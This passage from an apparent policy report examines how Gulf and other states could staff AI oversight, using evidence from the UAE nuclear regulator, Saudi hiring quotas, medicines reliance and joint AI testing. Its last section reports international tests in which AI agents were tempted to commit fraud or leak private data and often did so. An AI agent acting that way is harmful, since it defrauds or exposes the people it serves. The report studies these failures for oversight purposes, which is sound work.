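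The IAEA's reviews are better evidence than FANR's own numbers because experienced foreign regulators carried them out. Thomson reports that a follow-up mission in 2015 found significant progress. Al Bayan's *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تشيد بإنجازات الإمارات في الأمان النووي* (2026), an article from the state news agency, reports that another mission in November 2026 praised how FANR uses what it learns from Barakah's operation. The article also mentions work on developing the qualification requirements for FANR's staff, but it is unclear whether the reviewers were praising this work or asking for more of it.

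These missions, which the government invites, last a week or two and mainly compare a regulator's laws and procedures with international standards. They do not retest its most difficult technical decisions. The staff figures also leave out consultants. FANR said in 2016 that it wanted to need less outside technical support, but without a later figure to compare with 2011's 50%, nobody can say how far it succeeded.

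FANR may never need to replace all its foreign staff. The IAEA team wrote that a fully Emirati staff was "not a realistic or even desirable target", because access to foreign expertise was valuable in itself. The team recommended aiming for a reasonable share of citizens at every level, reached at a pace that did not endanger safety.

### The five-year wait for a licence

In 2011, the same reviewers asked FANR's managers what would happen if they were not convinced of the plant's safety by the planned start date in May 2017. The managers were certain they would accept a delay, and FANR later had to accept one.

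ENEC applied for an operating licence for the first two reactors in March 2015. While reviewing the application, FANR could enter the site at any time and demand any information it needed, including suppliers' trade secrets. By the time it licensed the first reactor in February 2020, it had reviewed 14,000 pages, carried out more than 185 inspections and made about 2,000 requests for more information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. That is more than one request a day, but some may have been minor, and the number of requests matters less than what FANR insisted on getting.

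In May 2017 ENEC postponed the first reactor's start to 2018, partly to improve the skills of the plant's staff, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In January 2018 FANR said publicly that Nawah was not ready for a licence (Arab News' *UAE nuclear plant operator not ready to get license yet* (2018)). Builders finished the reactor in March. In May Nawah, jointly owned by ENEC and KEPCO, announced that it would not load fuel until the end of 2019 or early 2020 because it needed time to complete operator training and obtain approvals (World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*).

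FANR was "not yet ready" to issue the licence in March 2019. It had almost finished reviewing the documents but was also checking the quality of construction and Nawah's organisation (World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*).

The main cause of the delay was probably a lack of trained staff at the operator, Nawah, since both Nawah and the regulator, FANR, pointed to it. FANR withheld the licence until Nawah had solved the problem. Nuclear Engineering International reports that FANR itself postponed the start to 2019 because of concerns about the staff's expertise, while Nawah presented the later schedule as the result of its own review. Both accounts could be true if Nawah knew that FANR would refuse the licence. FANR does not seem to have formally rejected the application.

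The delay is real evidence of FANR's authority, because the project cost $24.4 billion and a completed reactor produced no electricity for 23 months while it waited for a licence. But Nawah agreed, at least by May 2018, that it was not ready. FANR would have faced a harder test if the company had insisted it was ready and the government had wanted the electricity. The state also owned most of the plant, so it was delaying its own project. A foreign vendor would have had more reason to fight the delay.

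The delay is also better evidence of FANR's firmness than of its technical depth. A shortage of trained operators is fairly easy to see, because the operators have not yet passed their exams. A mistake in the reactor's design would have been much harder to find, and the public record has no example of FANR finding one that the Korean reviewers had missed.

### How foreign advisers learn to say less

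Viktorsson, a foreigner, told reporters that a state-owned company was not ready to run its reactor. Other foreign experts in the Gulf have been less frank. For *Adviser to the King* (2019), the political scientist Calvert Jones studied advisers to the region's rulers during 19 months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2017, interviewing more than 65 experts and watching some of them with members of ruling families at palace events. Most of the experts worked on education, and others on city planning, infrastructure or the economy.

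The experts were usually candid at first. They collected data that rulers had never seen and reported embarrassing problems, such as poorly qualified teachers. Their candour faded when they had to evaluate the rulers' plans, especially if they stayed for years or became responsible for carrying them out. They would often mention a problem once and drop it, or bury it in a cheerful presentation. They rarely lied outright, though one former consultant admitted inventing some performance indicators.

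An adviser in the UAE wrote a seven-year plan to reform all of the country's schools. While he was on holiday, the education minister cut it to five years, and the ruler of Dubai then cut it to three. The adviser went along with this despite his doubts. When another expert warned officials that no country had reformed its schools without investing a lot of time, they welcomed the chance to be the first.

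Jones attributes the silence mainly to insecurity. Employers could dismiss the experts at any time, and foreigners could also lose their visas. One curriculum specialist learned that "someone" had asked for her visa to be revoked. Rulers also blamed experts when reforms failed, then hired new ones and often gave them much the same instructions.

The study is limited because Jones did not choose the experts at random, and they may have overstated their own honesty. Jones also could not compare these reforms with similar ones that had no expert advisers. Jones notes that experts with narrower, more technical jobs sometimes improved decisions, which may help explain why FANR looks better. An inspector who has a regulation, a measurement and a legal duty to report has less room to be vague than an adviser on school reform.

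Foreign experts can also reduce public support for a government's reforms. In one of three experiments in Kuwait, Jones asked 281 students to read a mock news article about a reform. Support was about 5 percentage points lower when the article mentioned international experts. In another experiment, with 167 students, support was more than 20 points higher if the experts had lived in Kuwait for ten years than if they had arrived the day before. So experts drew the most support at the stage when, according to the interviews, they had become least candid. People may react differently to a foreign inspector who finds a danger than to foreign experts involved in a reform.

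### Contracts, visas and the next job

Suppose that the health ministry in the triage example hires a foreign engineer on a two-year contract. A three-year renewal would be worth $300,000 more to the engineer than the next best job. If an unwelcome report on the app lowers the chance of renewal from 80% to 50%, writing it costs the engineer $90,000 on average. The figures are invented, but they show why an honest person might wait for more data. If the visa depends on the job, a dismissal may also force the engineer's family to leave the country.

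The ministry can reduce this pressure by offering a single five-year contract that it can end early only for misconduct. The engineer then has no renewal to lose, but will start to think about the next employer, which may well be one of the few AI companies whose models the ministry has to assess. A cooling-off period would help, though the ministry would probably have to pay for it. The ministry could also borrow specialists from a foreign regulator that guarantees their old jobs. They could displease the ministry or the vendor without risking their careers, but might still be reluctant to displease their own government.

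Foreigners are also freer than citizens in some ways. An official from a small country may have a cousin at the company that sells the app, or hope to work for the minister who bought it. A foreigner has fewer such ties and can more easily go home after a quarrel. Foreigners may also hear things that rulers do not. One expert Jones interviewed said that teachers, parents and students described a different reality from the one the elite described to him.

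A ministry could therefore mix citizens and foreigners on its staff and have one of each sign every important finding. If it also published the findings, or at least sent them to an independent board, it could not quietly drop an inconvenient one. Jones similarly expects experts to do better where they have credible job security and where institutions review decisions properly.

### Who advises on AI in the Gulf

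There is much less public evidence about AI. None of the Gulf's AI bodies seems to publish a breakdown of its staff by nationality, as FANR does, so outsiders cannot say how much they depend on foreign staff. Consultants may well help to write AI rules, since they are common elsewhere in government. According to Jones, they are so common that some Saudis call their planning ministry the "Ministry of McKinsey". But Jones's study does not cover AI, so their role in writing AI rules is a guess based on other fields.

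The role of vendors is better documented. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, founded in 2019, both promotes AI and enforces the kingdom's data protection law. In 2020 it signed agreements with IBM, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, and Huawei agreed to help train Saudi AI engineers. Such training, like FANR's course at Nawah, gives people useful skills but also teaches them the company's view of its own technology.

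Abu Dhabi set up a council in January 2024 to direct its AI policy and investment. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chaired G42, the emirate's leading AI company, and G42's chief executive was a member. Three months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. The two companies backed the deal with assurances to the American and Emirati governments that they would develop and use AI safely. Because the council is not a regulator, the overlap breaks no rule of regulatory independence. But the UAE's nuclear law forbids board members of FANR, the nuclear regulator, to take part in the activities they regulate, even indirectly. An AI regulator in Abu Dhabi would need a similar rule, which would exclude some of the people who know most about AI there.

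### Advantages that an AI regulator lacks

FANR succeeded, as far as anyone can tell, under conditions that hardly any AI regulator has.

| | FANR at Barakah | A state overseeing a foreign frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Control before use | The operator could not load fuel without a licence | The vendor can usually launch without approval |
| Location | Inside the country, with five resident inspectors in 2016 | Mostly in data centres abroad |
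| Information | A legal right to everything, including suppliers' secrets | What the vendor agrees to share, or what a law can extract from abroad |
| Supplier's home state | Its regulator shared information and trained FANR's staff | Its government may ask the vendor to withhold the model |
| Standards | International standards and decades of Korean and American rules | No settled standard for many risks |
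| Time | Five years for a licence that can last 60 | A few months before the next version |

FANR could hire people who had spent their careers regulating reactors, but hardly anyone has regulated frontier AI for more than a few years. A state that recruits AI regulators abroad will therefore mostly find people who have built or tested models. They will understand the technology but may never have written an order that has to withstand a legal challenge.

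FANR also had time to train Emiratis, who made up 66% of its staff after nine years. At that pace, an AI regulator started in 2026 would reach the same share of local staff in 2035, when the systems its first recruits had learned to test would be long out of date. It would have to keep retraining both local and foreign staff.

The triage ministry is in a better position than a state facing a frontier developer. It can keep the app out of public clinics until the vendor answers its questions, much as FANR kept fuel out of the reactor. It could hire two foreign evaluation specialists for five years and have each write and score test cases with a local clinician or statistician. In the fourth year, the local staff could run a full test alone while the specialists repeated it separately. If the local team missed faults that the specialists found, the ministry would still have a year to respond.

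## Do hiring quotas for nationals build expertise?

A ministry that hires foreign specialists will eventually face pressure to replace them with citizens. Governments usually do this through labour nationalization, which requires employers to hire a certain share of nationals. All six Gulf monarchies set such quotas for private companies. The best evidence comes from Saudi Arabia, where the quotas led companies to hire more Saudis. It is much less clear whether the quotas helped Saudis learn to do work that foreigners had done before, as a regulator's staff would need to.

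### How Nitaqat graded companies

In 2011 foreigners made up 90% of Saudi Arabia's private-sector workforce outside oil, while unemployment among people aged 20 to 25 was 40%. The government had set hiring quotas since 1995 but had rarely enforced them. That June the labour ministry launched Nitaqat ("bands"), a much stricter programme, which *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (Peck, 2017) describes in detail.

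The ministry sorted almost all companies with at least ten employees into four colour bands by the share of Saudis on their staff. The cut-offs depended on industry and size. A construction company with 50 to 499 employees was Red below 2%, Yellow from 2%, Green from 6% and Platinum from 28%. Such a company with 5 Saudis and 95 foreigners was therefore Yellow, and could reach Green by replacing one foreigner with a Saudi.

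The rewards and penalties mostly concerned visas for foreign workers, which few companies could do without. Green and Platinum companies got visas faster and could hire foreigners away from Red and Yellow companies without the employer's consent. Red companies could not obtain new visas or open new branches, and from November 2011 they could not renew existing visas either. Yellow companies lost the ability to renew visas three months later. The ministry intended the penalties to make it nearly impossible for a company to stay Red and survive.

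Officials took the number of Saudis at each company from social security records and averaged it over 13 weeks, so a company gained little by hiring people for a few days. A disabled Saudi counted as four employees and a former prisoner as two, but an engineer counted the same as a receptionist. That made sense for a programme against unemployment, but it gave a company rushing to meet its quota no reason to look for skilled Saudis.

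### What the quotas did to companies

Peck used the ministry's weekly records on 116,873 companies from July 2011 to October 2012. She looked for a change in how hiring varied with Saudi share at the border between Yellow and Green, because companies with many Saudis differ from those with few in other ways, and simply comparing them would have been misleading. Companies below the border had to raise their Saudi share by however much they fell short, while those above it didn't have to change anything. If hiring starts to depend on distance from the border exactly at the border, the quota is the likely cause.

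Near the border, companies hired about 0.24 more Saudis for each additional one they needed, so a company that was eight Saudis short hired roughly one more than a company that was four short. Companies further below the border also shrank more and closed more often, although the estimated effect on closures varied greatly with the statistical method.

The kink provides little evidence about companies far from the border. To estimate the effect of the whole programme, Peck compared Red and Yellow companies with Green ones of similar size in the same industry. The table shows her estimates of Nitaqat's effects by October 2012, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

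| | Companies that existed in July 2011 | Companies founded later |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs for Saudis | +63,000 (−57,000 to +184,000) | +30,000 (+15,000 to +45,000) |
| Jobs for foreigners | −934,000 (−1,143,000 to −724,000) | +72,000 (+23,000 to +121,000) |
| All jobs | −948,000 (−1,204,000 to −693,000) | +102,000 (+41,000 to +164,000) |
| Number of companies | −11,000 (−12,000 to −9,000) | No estimate |

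Peck estimated each row separately, so the first two do not add up exactly to the third. The losses are relative to what would have happened without the quotas, and employment in the regulated companies still grew. The closure rate was 28%, instead of 19% without the quotas. Some companies counted as closed may have only shrunk below ten employees or re-registered under another name, though Peck found no cluster of companies just below the limit.

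The estimate of 63,000 Saudi jobs is weak on its own because the interval includes zero. The ministry claimed 250,000 in the first year. The kink is better evidence that the quotas caused some hiring. Cortes, Kasoolu and Pan (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Firm Outcomes* by comparing companies above and below the Green cut-off between December 2011 and December 2012. Companies below the cut-off raised their Saudi share by 3 to 5 percentage points more than the others, and also cut their total workforce by 8% to 20%.

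Cortes and colleagues found an effect on closures of between 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points, much smaller than Peck's estimate. One likely reason is that their comparison began after Red companies had lost visa renewals, so it missed the earliest closures.

### The cost of the first hire

About two thirds of the companies in Peck's data had no Saudi employees when Nitaqat began, and the additional closures were concentrated among them. She found no significant effect on closures among companies with at least one Saudi employee. The first Saudi employee was apparently much more expensive than the next few.

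Miller, Peck and Seflek studied one such starting cost in *Missing Women, Integration Costs, and Big Push Policies*. Saudi rules at the time required separate workspaces and entrances for women. In January 2009, 73% of private companies with at least five Saudi employees employed no Saudi women. Chance alone would have left about 43% with none, given the jobs these companies offered.

A second entrance costs the same whether a company hires one woman or thirty. In the model that Miller and colleagues use, a company pays this cost if

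*n* × *θ* > *c* / *β*,

where *n* is the number of vacancies, *θ* the chance that the best candidate for a vacancy is a woman, *c* the fixed cost, and *β* a measure of how much candidates differ in quality. The left side is simply the number of women the company expects to hire. Nitaqat raised *n* because companies suddenly needed more Saudis, and for many of them it then became worth building the entrance.

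The number of Saudi women working in private companies rose from 56,000 in 2010 to 606,000 at the end of 2017, and their share of all Saudis working in those companies rose from 8% to 32%. Other reforms in those years also helped. But all-male companies below their quota started hiring women more often than those above it, which is hard to explain without the Nitaqat quotas. The change seemed to last. Six months after a company hired its first woman, 26% of its new hires were women, the same share as in similar companies that had employed women for longer.

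This is the most encouraging evidence for quotas, but many unemployed Saudi women were already well educated, so the quotas only had to remove an obstacle to hiring them. A quota might similarly lead an AI regulator to set up a proper training scheme, which is hardly worth the trouble for one recruit but may be for ten. The quota would not help much if the country had nobody ready to train.

### From the payroll to the work itself

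Governments usually report how many citizens are on the payroll. That figure does not show how many of them hold skilled posts, or whether they could do the work if the foreign staff left.

Saudi Arabia's quotas increased the hiring of nationals but did not necessarily build expertise. Cortes and colleagues found that companies below the cut-off increased their hiring of Saudis with at most a secondary education more than their hiring of better-educated Saudis. Among exporters, the hiring of highly educated Saudis did not change relative to companies above the cut-off. For exporters below the cut-off that continued to sell abroad, the value of exports fell by 22% to 29% compared with those above it. These results cover only one year, and Cortes and colleagues acknowledge that Saudi workers may become more productive with experience.

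Some companies in the UAE give a citizen a contract and a work permit but no real job, which the labour ministry, MoHRE (2025), calls "fake Emiratisation". The ministry found 405 cases in the first half of 2025 and, according to *UAE cracks down on 377 fake Emiratisation cases* (Al Amir, 2026), 377 cases at 266 companies in the first half of 2026. Violations fell by 34.5% in 2025 as a whole, according to *UAE cracks down on fake Emiratisation* (Khalil, 2026).

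The ministry calls the problem limited. Private companies employed more than 190,000 Emiratis by mid-2026 (Ata (2026), in *Record milestone*), so the known cases of fictitious employment amount to about two in every thousand. This is a minimum, because employees who are paid for doing nothing have little reason to complain, and their employers have even less. Khaleej Times reported that one company registered 113 citizens in fictitious posts before the government fined it 10 million dirhams ($2.7 million).

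Saudi inspectors found 13,509 "invalid employment relationships" in the first three months of 2026 and removed them from the Nitaqat count, according to Gulf News' *Inspection teams conducted around 250,000 field visits to private firms*. The inspectors had selected about 91,000 suspicious cases, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary jobs. Hiring people to fill a quota is probably more common than outright fraud. Cortes and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Muhammad Sadi in which most employers admitted to doing this. Peck says only that the survey showed concern about the practice.

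### Quotas for engineers

Both governments now pay more attention to skilled posts. Since 30 June 2026, Saudi companies with five or more engineers have had to fill 30% of their engineering posts with Saudis, up from 25% (Fragomen, *Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The rule covers 46 professions and sets a minimum salary of 8,000 riyals ($2,130) a month (Arab News, *Kingdom raises Saudization targets in key professions*). Only people with a recognised degree and a valid registration with the Saudi Council of Engineers count towards the quota (Clyde & Co, *The first Saudisation updates of 2026*, 2026). The quota for project managers will be 70% from February 2027 (Qayum and Al Awfii, *Saudi Arabia announces further Saudisation increases for key professions*, 2026).

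In the UAE, companies with at least 50 employees have had to raise the share of Emiratis in skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, with the aim of adding ten points by 2026. From 2023 they paid 6,000 dirhams ($1,630) a month for each citizen they failed to hire, according to the UAE Government's *Emiratis' employment in the private sector*. Ata reports that about 95% of the companies met their targets for the first half of 2026.

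The Saudi engineering rule is a clear improvement on the original Nitaqat formula, because a company can't meet it by hiring Saudis as receptionists. But it still measures engineers' qualifications rather than the work they do. A company with ten engineers needs three Saudis, and it could meet that quota by having them write site reports while the seven foreigners design the bridge. The company would still be unable to design a bridge without foreigners.

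It is also hard to tell whether quotas increase the number of engineers or only move them around. Saudis made up about 34% of the 448,528 engineers, technicians and specialists working in Saudi Arabia in 2024, according to Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s nationalization quota aims to deepen the Kingdom’s tech talent*. That share is already above the new quota, but it includes technicians and is not limited to private companies. A useful evaluation would follow the same people for several years and record which tasks they could do alone, but neither government appears to have published one.

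### Botswana and the Congo

The private companies in Peck's data mostly built or sold things. A regulator is more like the civil services of countries that became independent in the 1960s, where foreigners held most senior posts and citizens expected to replace them quickly.

Botswana was slow to replace its foreign officials with citizens. It had 22 university graduates at independence in 1966, according to *An African Success Story* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2003). Its first president, Seretse Khama, resisted calls to replace foreign officials before qualified citizens were available. The government kept expatriates in senior posts for many years while it sent citizens abroad to study. A foreigner even succeeded a citizen at the central bank, where Festus Mogae, a future president, became governor in 1980 and Charles Kikonyogo, a Ugandan, took over soon afterwards.

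Botswana relied on foreign staff and still stood up to a foreign company. With help from foreign economists and lawyers, the government renegotiated its diamond agreement with De Beers and by 1975 had raised its share in the mining company from 15% to 50%. De Beers knew far more about diamonds than any official in Gaborone, much as an AI vendor knows more about its model than a regulator does. The nationality of Botswana's advisers mattered less than whether they could interpret the company's figures and were on the government's side.

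When the Belgian Congo, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, became independent in June 1960, it had fewer than 30 university graduates, and Congolese held only three of the nearly 5,000 senior administrative posts. The army mutinied within days, and most of the roughly 10,000 Belgian officials fled in the following weeks. Many public services broke down, and the United Nations had to send doctors, engineers and administrators as well as soldiers.

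It is tempting to conclude that Botswana succeeded because it was slow. Two other countries make that doubtful.

| Country | Replacement of foreign officials | Trained citizens at the start | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana, independent in 1966 | Gradual, over decades | Very few | Capable administration and very fast growth |
| Malawi, independent in 1964 | Gradual | Few | Stability under a dictator, lasting poverty |
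| Singapore, self-governing from 1959 | Mostly within a few years | Many, from local colleges | Capable administration and very fast growth |
| Congo, independent in 1960 | Mostly within weeks | Almost none | Breakdown of services and civil war |

Malawi's leader, Hastings Banda, also kept many foreign officials, and his ministers' anger about this contributed to a cabinet revolt in 1964. Malawi remained one of the poorest countries in the world. Singapore replaced its British officials quickly and did very well, because it had been training doctors, teachers and administrators locally for decades. The number of citizens ready to take over explains these results better than the pace of replacement does. Botswana had to go slowly because it had so few, and it used the time to train more.

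Even this explanation rests on only four countries. The Congo also had a mutiny, a secession and a Belgian military intervention within two weeks of independence, and no training scheme would have prevented all of that. Botswana had diamonds and a small, fairly united population. Economic growth is also a crude measure of how good officials are.

The Congo does show the danger of postponing training while the foreigners are still there. In 1955 the Belgian academic Jef van Bilsen proposed preparing the colony for independence over 30 years, causing an outcry among the many Belgians who thought this far too fast. The Congo became independent less than five years later. A state that relies on foreign AI specialists could also lose them sooner than it expects, for example if their home government restricts such work or an AI company offers them all jobs.

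### Quotas for AI evaluators

No study appears to have measured how hiring quotas for nationals affect AI oversight. Evidence from other fields suggests that a simple percentage would be a bad target for a team of evaluators, mainly because the team is so small.

Suppose a regulator has ten evaluators, four of them citizens, and the government wants half to be citizens. The regulator can reach the target by hiring two more citizens, which makes six out of twelve, or by letting two foreigners go, which makes four out of eight. Letting foreigners go is faster and saves money, but the team loses a fifth of its people. Companies under Nitaqat often ended up smaller too. Even if the regulator hires instead, one citizen's resignation puts it below the target again, and the director will be tempted to fill the gap with whoever is available.

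The damage that Peck could see in the closure figures would be much harder to notice in a public body. A construction company will probably lose customers if its best engineers leave. When a regulator loses its best evaluators, it will find fewer faults, and its minister may take this as a sign that AI systems have become safer.

Quotas for private companies can also hurt a regulator. If a company has to pay 6,000 dirhams a month for each missing citizen, hiring a qualified one saves it about $20,000 a year. It can use some of that money to recruit the regulator's staff. AI companies already pay far more than regulators do, and a quota that includes AI specialists would widen the gap. It might also deter foreign audit firms, although a rule like the Saudi one for engineers, which applies only to firms with at least five, would not cover a firm with four evaluators.

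Evaluators' skills also go out of date much faster than civil engineers'. A civil engineer's degree is still useful after twenty years, so the Saudi rule can reasonably rely on it. A certificate for evaluators would have to expire after a year or two, and someone competent would have to set the new exam.

A better target would specify the work that citizens on the staff must be able to do. The health ministry in the triage example could promise that within three years its citizen staff will be able to test the app for missed asthma attacks without help, from writing the cases to defending the result to the vendor. It could check this once a year by planting a fault for them to find, as it might when checking an outside auditor. The number of citizens employed would not determine the result, since the ministry might pass with three on a staff of ten or fail with nine.

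## Which evaluations should a state do itself, buy, or take from other states?

Even if a health ministry's own staff can test a triage app for missed asthma attacks, other ministries may be using foreign AI systems to mark exams, screen loan applications or answer questions about benefits. The frontier models these systems are built on also carry risks that no clinician can assess. The government can't hire a separate team for each system, so for every evaluation it has to decide whether to do the work itself, pay someone else, or use another state's results.

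### Which audits need a public body

Stein and colleagues compared nine American industries and developed a three-step procedure for choosing an auditor. The first step is to judge how critical the audit is, based on the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying the company's claims and the sensitivity of the information the auditor will see. The second is to ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. The answer depends partly on the number of audits, because a public body can examine a handful of nuclear operators but not every radio device on sale. The last step is to choose the type of auditor that fits, from the company's own staff to a public body.

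On this basis, they would involve public bodies directly in evaluations that need grey-box or white-box access and concern critical risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance, much of its security, and its models' results on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).

The procedure is more useful for sorting audits than for deciding how much public checking AI needs overall. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on seven factors, using rough measures such as specialists' salaries and the number of news results about the industry's risks. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and credit ratings 1.5. Frontier AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions. AI could therefore belong near credit ratings, which private bodies mostly check, or above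 cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues estimated staffing by dividing the number of public auditors in each industry by that industry's revenue and applying the ratio to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

| American industry | Public staff who audit it | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
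| Aviation | About 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Fewer than 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Telecommunications devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The highest estimate is based on about 40 officials and a very small market, so a modest error in either figure would change it a lot. The method also becomes less plausible as the industry grows. If the AI industry's revenue reached $250 billion, applying the aviation ratio would give 6,000 to 9,000 auditors, even if companies released no more models than before. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is an imperfect guide to the demand for audits.

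They also asked 11 experts in early 2024 how many people it would take to audit one model. The experts expected that, if the risks proved serious, each of four kinds of test might soon need 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks by specialists in areas such as biological weapons, tests with additional tools or access to the model's internals, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. Judging the results would take another 3 to 20 people for a month, bringing the total to between 43 and 420 person-months for one model. Standard benchmarks would take at most eight person-weeks.

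AISI's record suggests that the lower end of the experts' range is realistic. Even if 100 technical staff had done nothing else for two years, they would have averaged at most 80 person-months on each of the more than 30 systems it studied. The AI Office's unit of 36 people has 432 person-months a year, enough for ten models at the bottom of the range or one at the top.

Salaries for 43 to 420 person-months of work would total $430,000 to $4.2 million at the top of the AI Office's pay range. At $1 million a year, which technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn, they would total $3.6 million to $35 million. A state that buys a deep evaluation from specialists at market rates could therefore pay several times what it would cost in-house, if it could hire the same people on government pay.

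Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies, or auditors appointed by those bodies, to do the work that needs the deepest access, but later events have also complicated this division of labour. Anthropic has since given METR, a private non-profit, employee-like access, while AISI temporarily lost early access to American models at the US government's request. Stein and colleagues also assumed a market of six developers, but 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice by September 2025. More companies mean more audits, which by their own reasoning strengthens the case for private auditors.

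### When buying works

Outsourcing generally works best when the buyer can specify the quality it wants, check it and replace the supplier. A ministry that hires a firm to repaint a hospital can do all three. The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in a 1997 paper on prisons that a contractor has a strong incentive to cut costs in ways the contract doesn't forbid. If such cuts could do serious harm, the state may do better to employ people itself.

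A test of the triage app on 300 written cases meets these conditions fairly well. The contract can specify the illnesses and languages, two clinicians can rescore a sample, and another hospital could take over the work. An open-ended search for dangerous behaviour in a frontier model meets none of them. Nobody can list in advance every attack the evaluators should try. A report of no serious problems could mean that the model is safe or that the evaluators gave up early. Very few organisations could replace the evaluators.

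A ministry can also accidentally make a supplier harder to replace. If the contractor owns the test cases, the scoring code and the records of the app's answers, a new contractor has to start again and can't compare its results with last year's. The ministry should insist on owning all of these, even if that raises the price.

Whether it is cheaper to hire an evaluator or a contractor also depends on how many evaluations a ministry needs. Suppose an in-house evaluator costs $120,000 a year and can complete four evaluations, while a contractor charges $50,000 for each. The contractor is cheaper if the ministry needs only two a year, at $100,000 in total, but the employee is cheaper if it needs three or four. These figures are invented and leave out equipment and the time it takes to supervise a contractor.

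The state can also split the work by having one organisation design a test and another run it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways to develop a test: a public institute can do it alone, work with contractors, fund others through grants, or leave it to the AI company. They suggest first finding out who is able to develop the test, then which of them are suitable. If harm could be imminent and no good test exists, they would let whoever can develop one fastest do so. Many tests of biological risk need no classified information, because they measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems, so secrecy is a weaker reason for keeping the work in-house than it may seem.

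However, splitting the work can make results harder to interpret. Thurnherr and colleagues note that evaluators may first need to know a lot about how a test was developed. A ministry that buys a test without documentation of its development may get a score its staff can't explain.

### How small medicines regulators borrow

Medicines regulators have long faced the same shortage of specialists. Many of them practise reliance, which means they use another regulator's assessment but make the final decision themselves. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends reliance, and one of its procedures gives national regulators confidential assessment reports from stricter agencies. In December 2022 the procedure covered 47 countries and seven of these agencies, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*. A national regulator has 90 days to review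 an application after accepting it, and the medicine must be the same one that the stricter agency approved.

South Africa has some of the clearest evidence on how relying on other states' evaluations affects speed. Its medicines regulator, SAHPRA, inherited a backlog of about 16,000 applications when it replaced an older body in 2018. SAHPRA could do a shorter review of any application that came with a full report from a trusted foreign regulator. *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance* (2023), by Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, some of whom worked at SAHPRA, reports that new medicines took a median of 446 days from application to approval with shorter reviews and 619 days with full ones. SAHPRA had cleared the backlog by December 2022.

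Applications were not assigned to shorter or full reviews at random, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Multinational companies more often supplied complete reports, and they may also have been better at answering SAHPRA's questions. Companies took a median of 34 days to respond on chemistry and manufacturing in the shorter reviews, compared with 105 days in the full ones. But SAHPRA's own work on those sections also took less time, 91 days compared with 179, which is harder to attribute entirely to better applicants.

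Reliance cut the total time for the chemistry and manufacturing review by 56%, and for the clinical review by 30%. Clinical reviewers often departed from the foreign regulator's conclusions even though they had its report. In 37 of 50 cases, the South African instructions listed additional groups of patients who should not take the medicine. Danks and colleagues think the reviewers were cautious and perhaps distrustful of reliance, but also mention that the reviewers may have had South African patients in mind. The study can't show which explanation is right.

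The greatest limitation was the supply of foreign regulators' reports. Only 20% to 30% of the applications qualified for a shorter review. Companies gave SAHPRA more than 130 letters authorising it to request the reports directly from those regulators, but it received fewer than five complete reports that way. Most of the reports it received came from the companies themselves.

An AI regulator could copy this. The triage ministry could require the vendor to hand over every report that a public institute has written on the app or its underlying model, with a signed list so that it can't quietly leave out the bad ones. The vendor may need the institute's permission to share them, and if it rents its model from a frontier company, it may never have seen the reports.

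Reliance would still be harder for AI than for medicines. SAHPRA's assessors complained that when companies changed a medicine after its foreign approval, it became harder to confirm that the two products were the same. AI systems change more often, so a report is of little use unless it identifies the exact version. AI also has no equivalent of the European Medicines Agency, whose approval another country can adopt. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but does not approve them. AISI says the agreement it announced with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 covers best practices and research findings.

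*Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*, which presents an industry perspective, makes a good case for trying to rely on other states' evaluations anyway. It points out that this frees staff to watch for problems after a product is on sale. No foreign institute will do that monitoring for an AI regulator.

### What joint testing has produced

Ten public bodies, including AISI, CAISI and the AI Office, belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only African member. The network published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint tests.

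The test published in February 2025 compared safeguards in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models. Native speakers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy they were weaker in English, which a regulator could not have predicted from the English results.

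The next test covered AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a bank account. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud or tempted it to leak private data. The stronger of two models behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, and the weaker in 23%. Each result came from a single run. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of about 40%, chance can shift the result by about eight percentage points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

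These exercises spread the work among members more than the capacity to do it. Singapore led the multilingual test, ran the models in all ten languages and wrote the scoring guide, while Kenya scored and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. Kenya had a larger role in the test of agents, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model in either test. They found no such record for Canada either, so national income can't fully explain how the work was divided. Australia ran its own tests in both exercises, and the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

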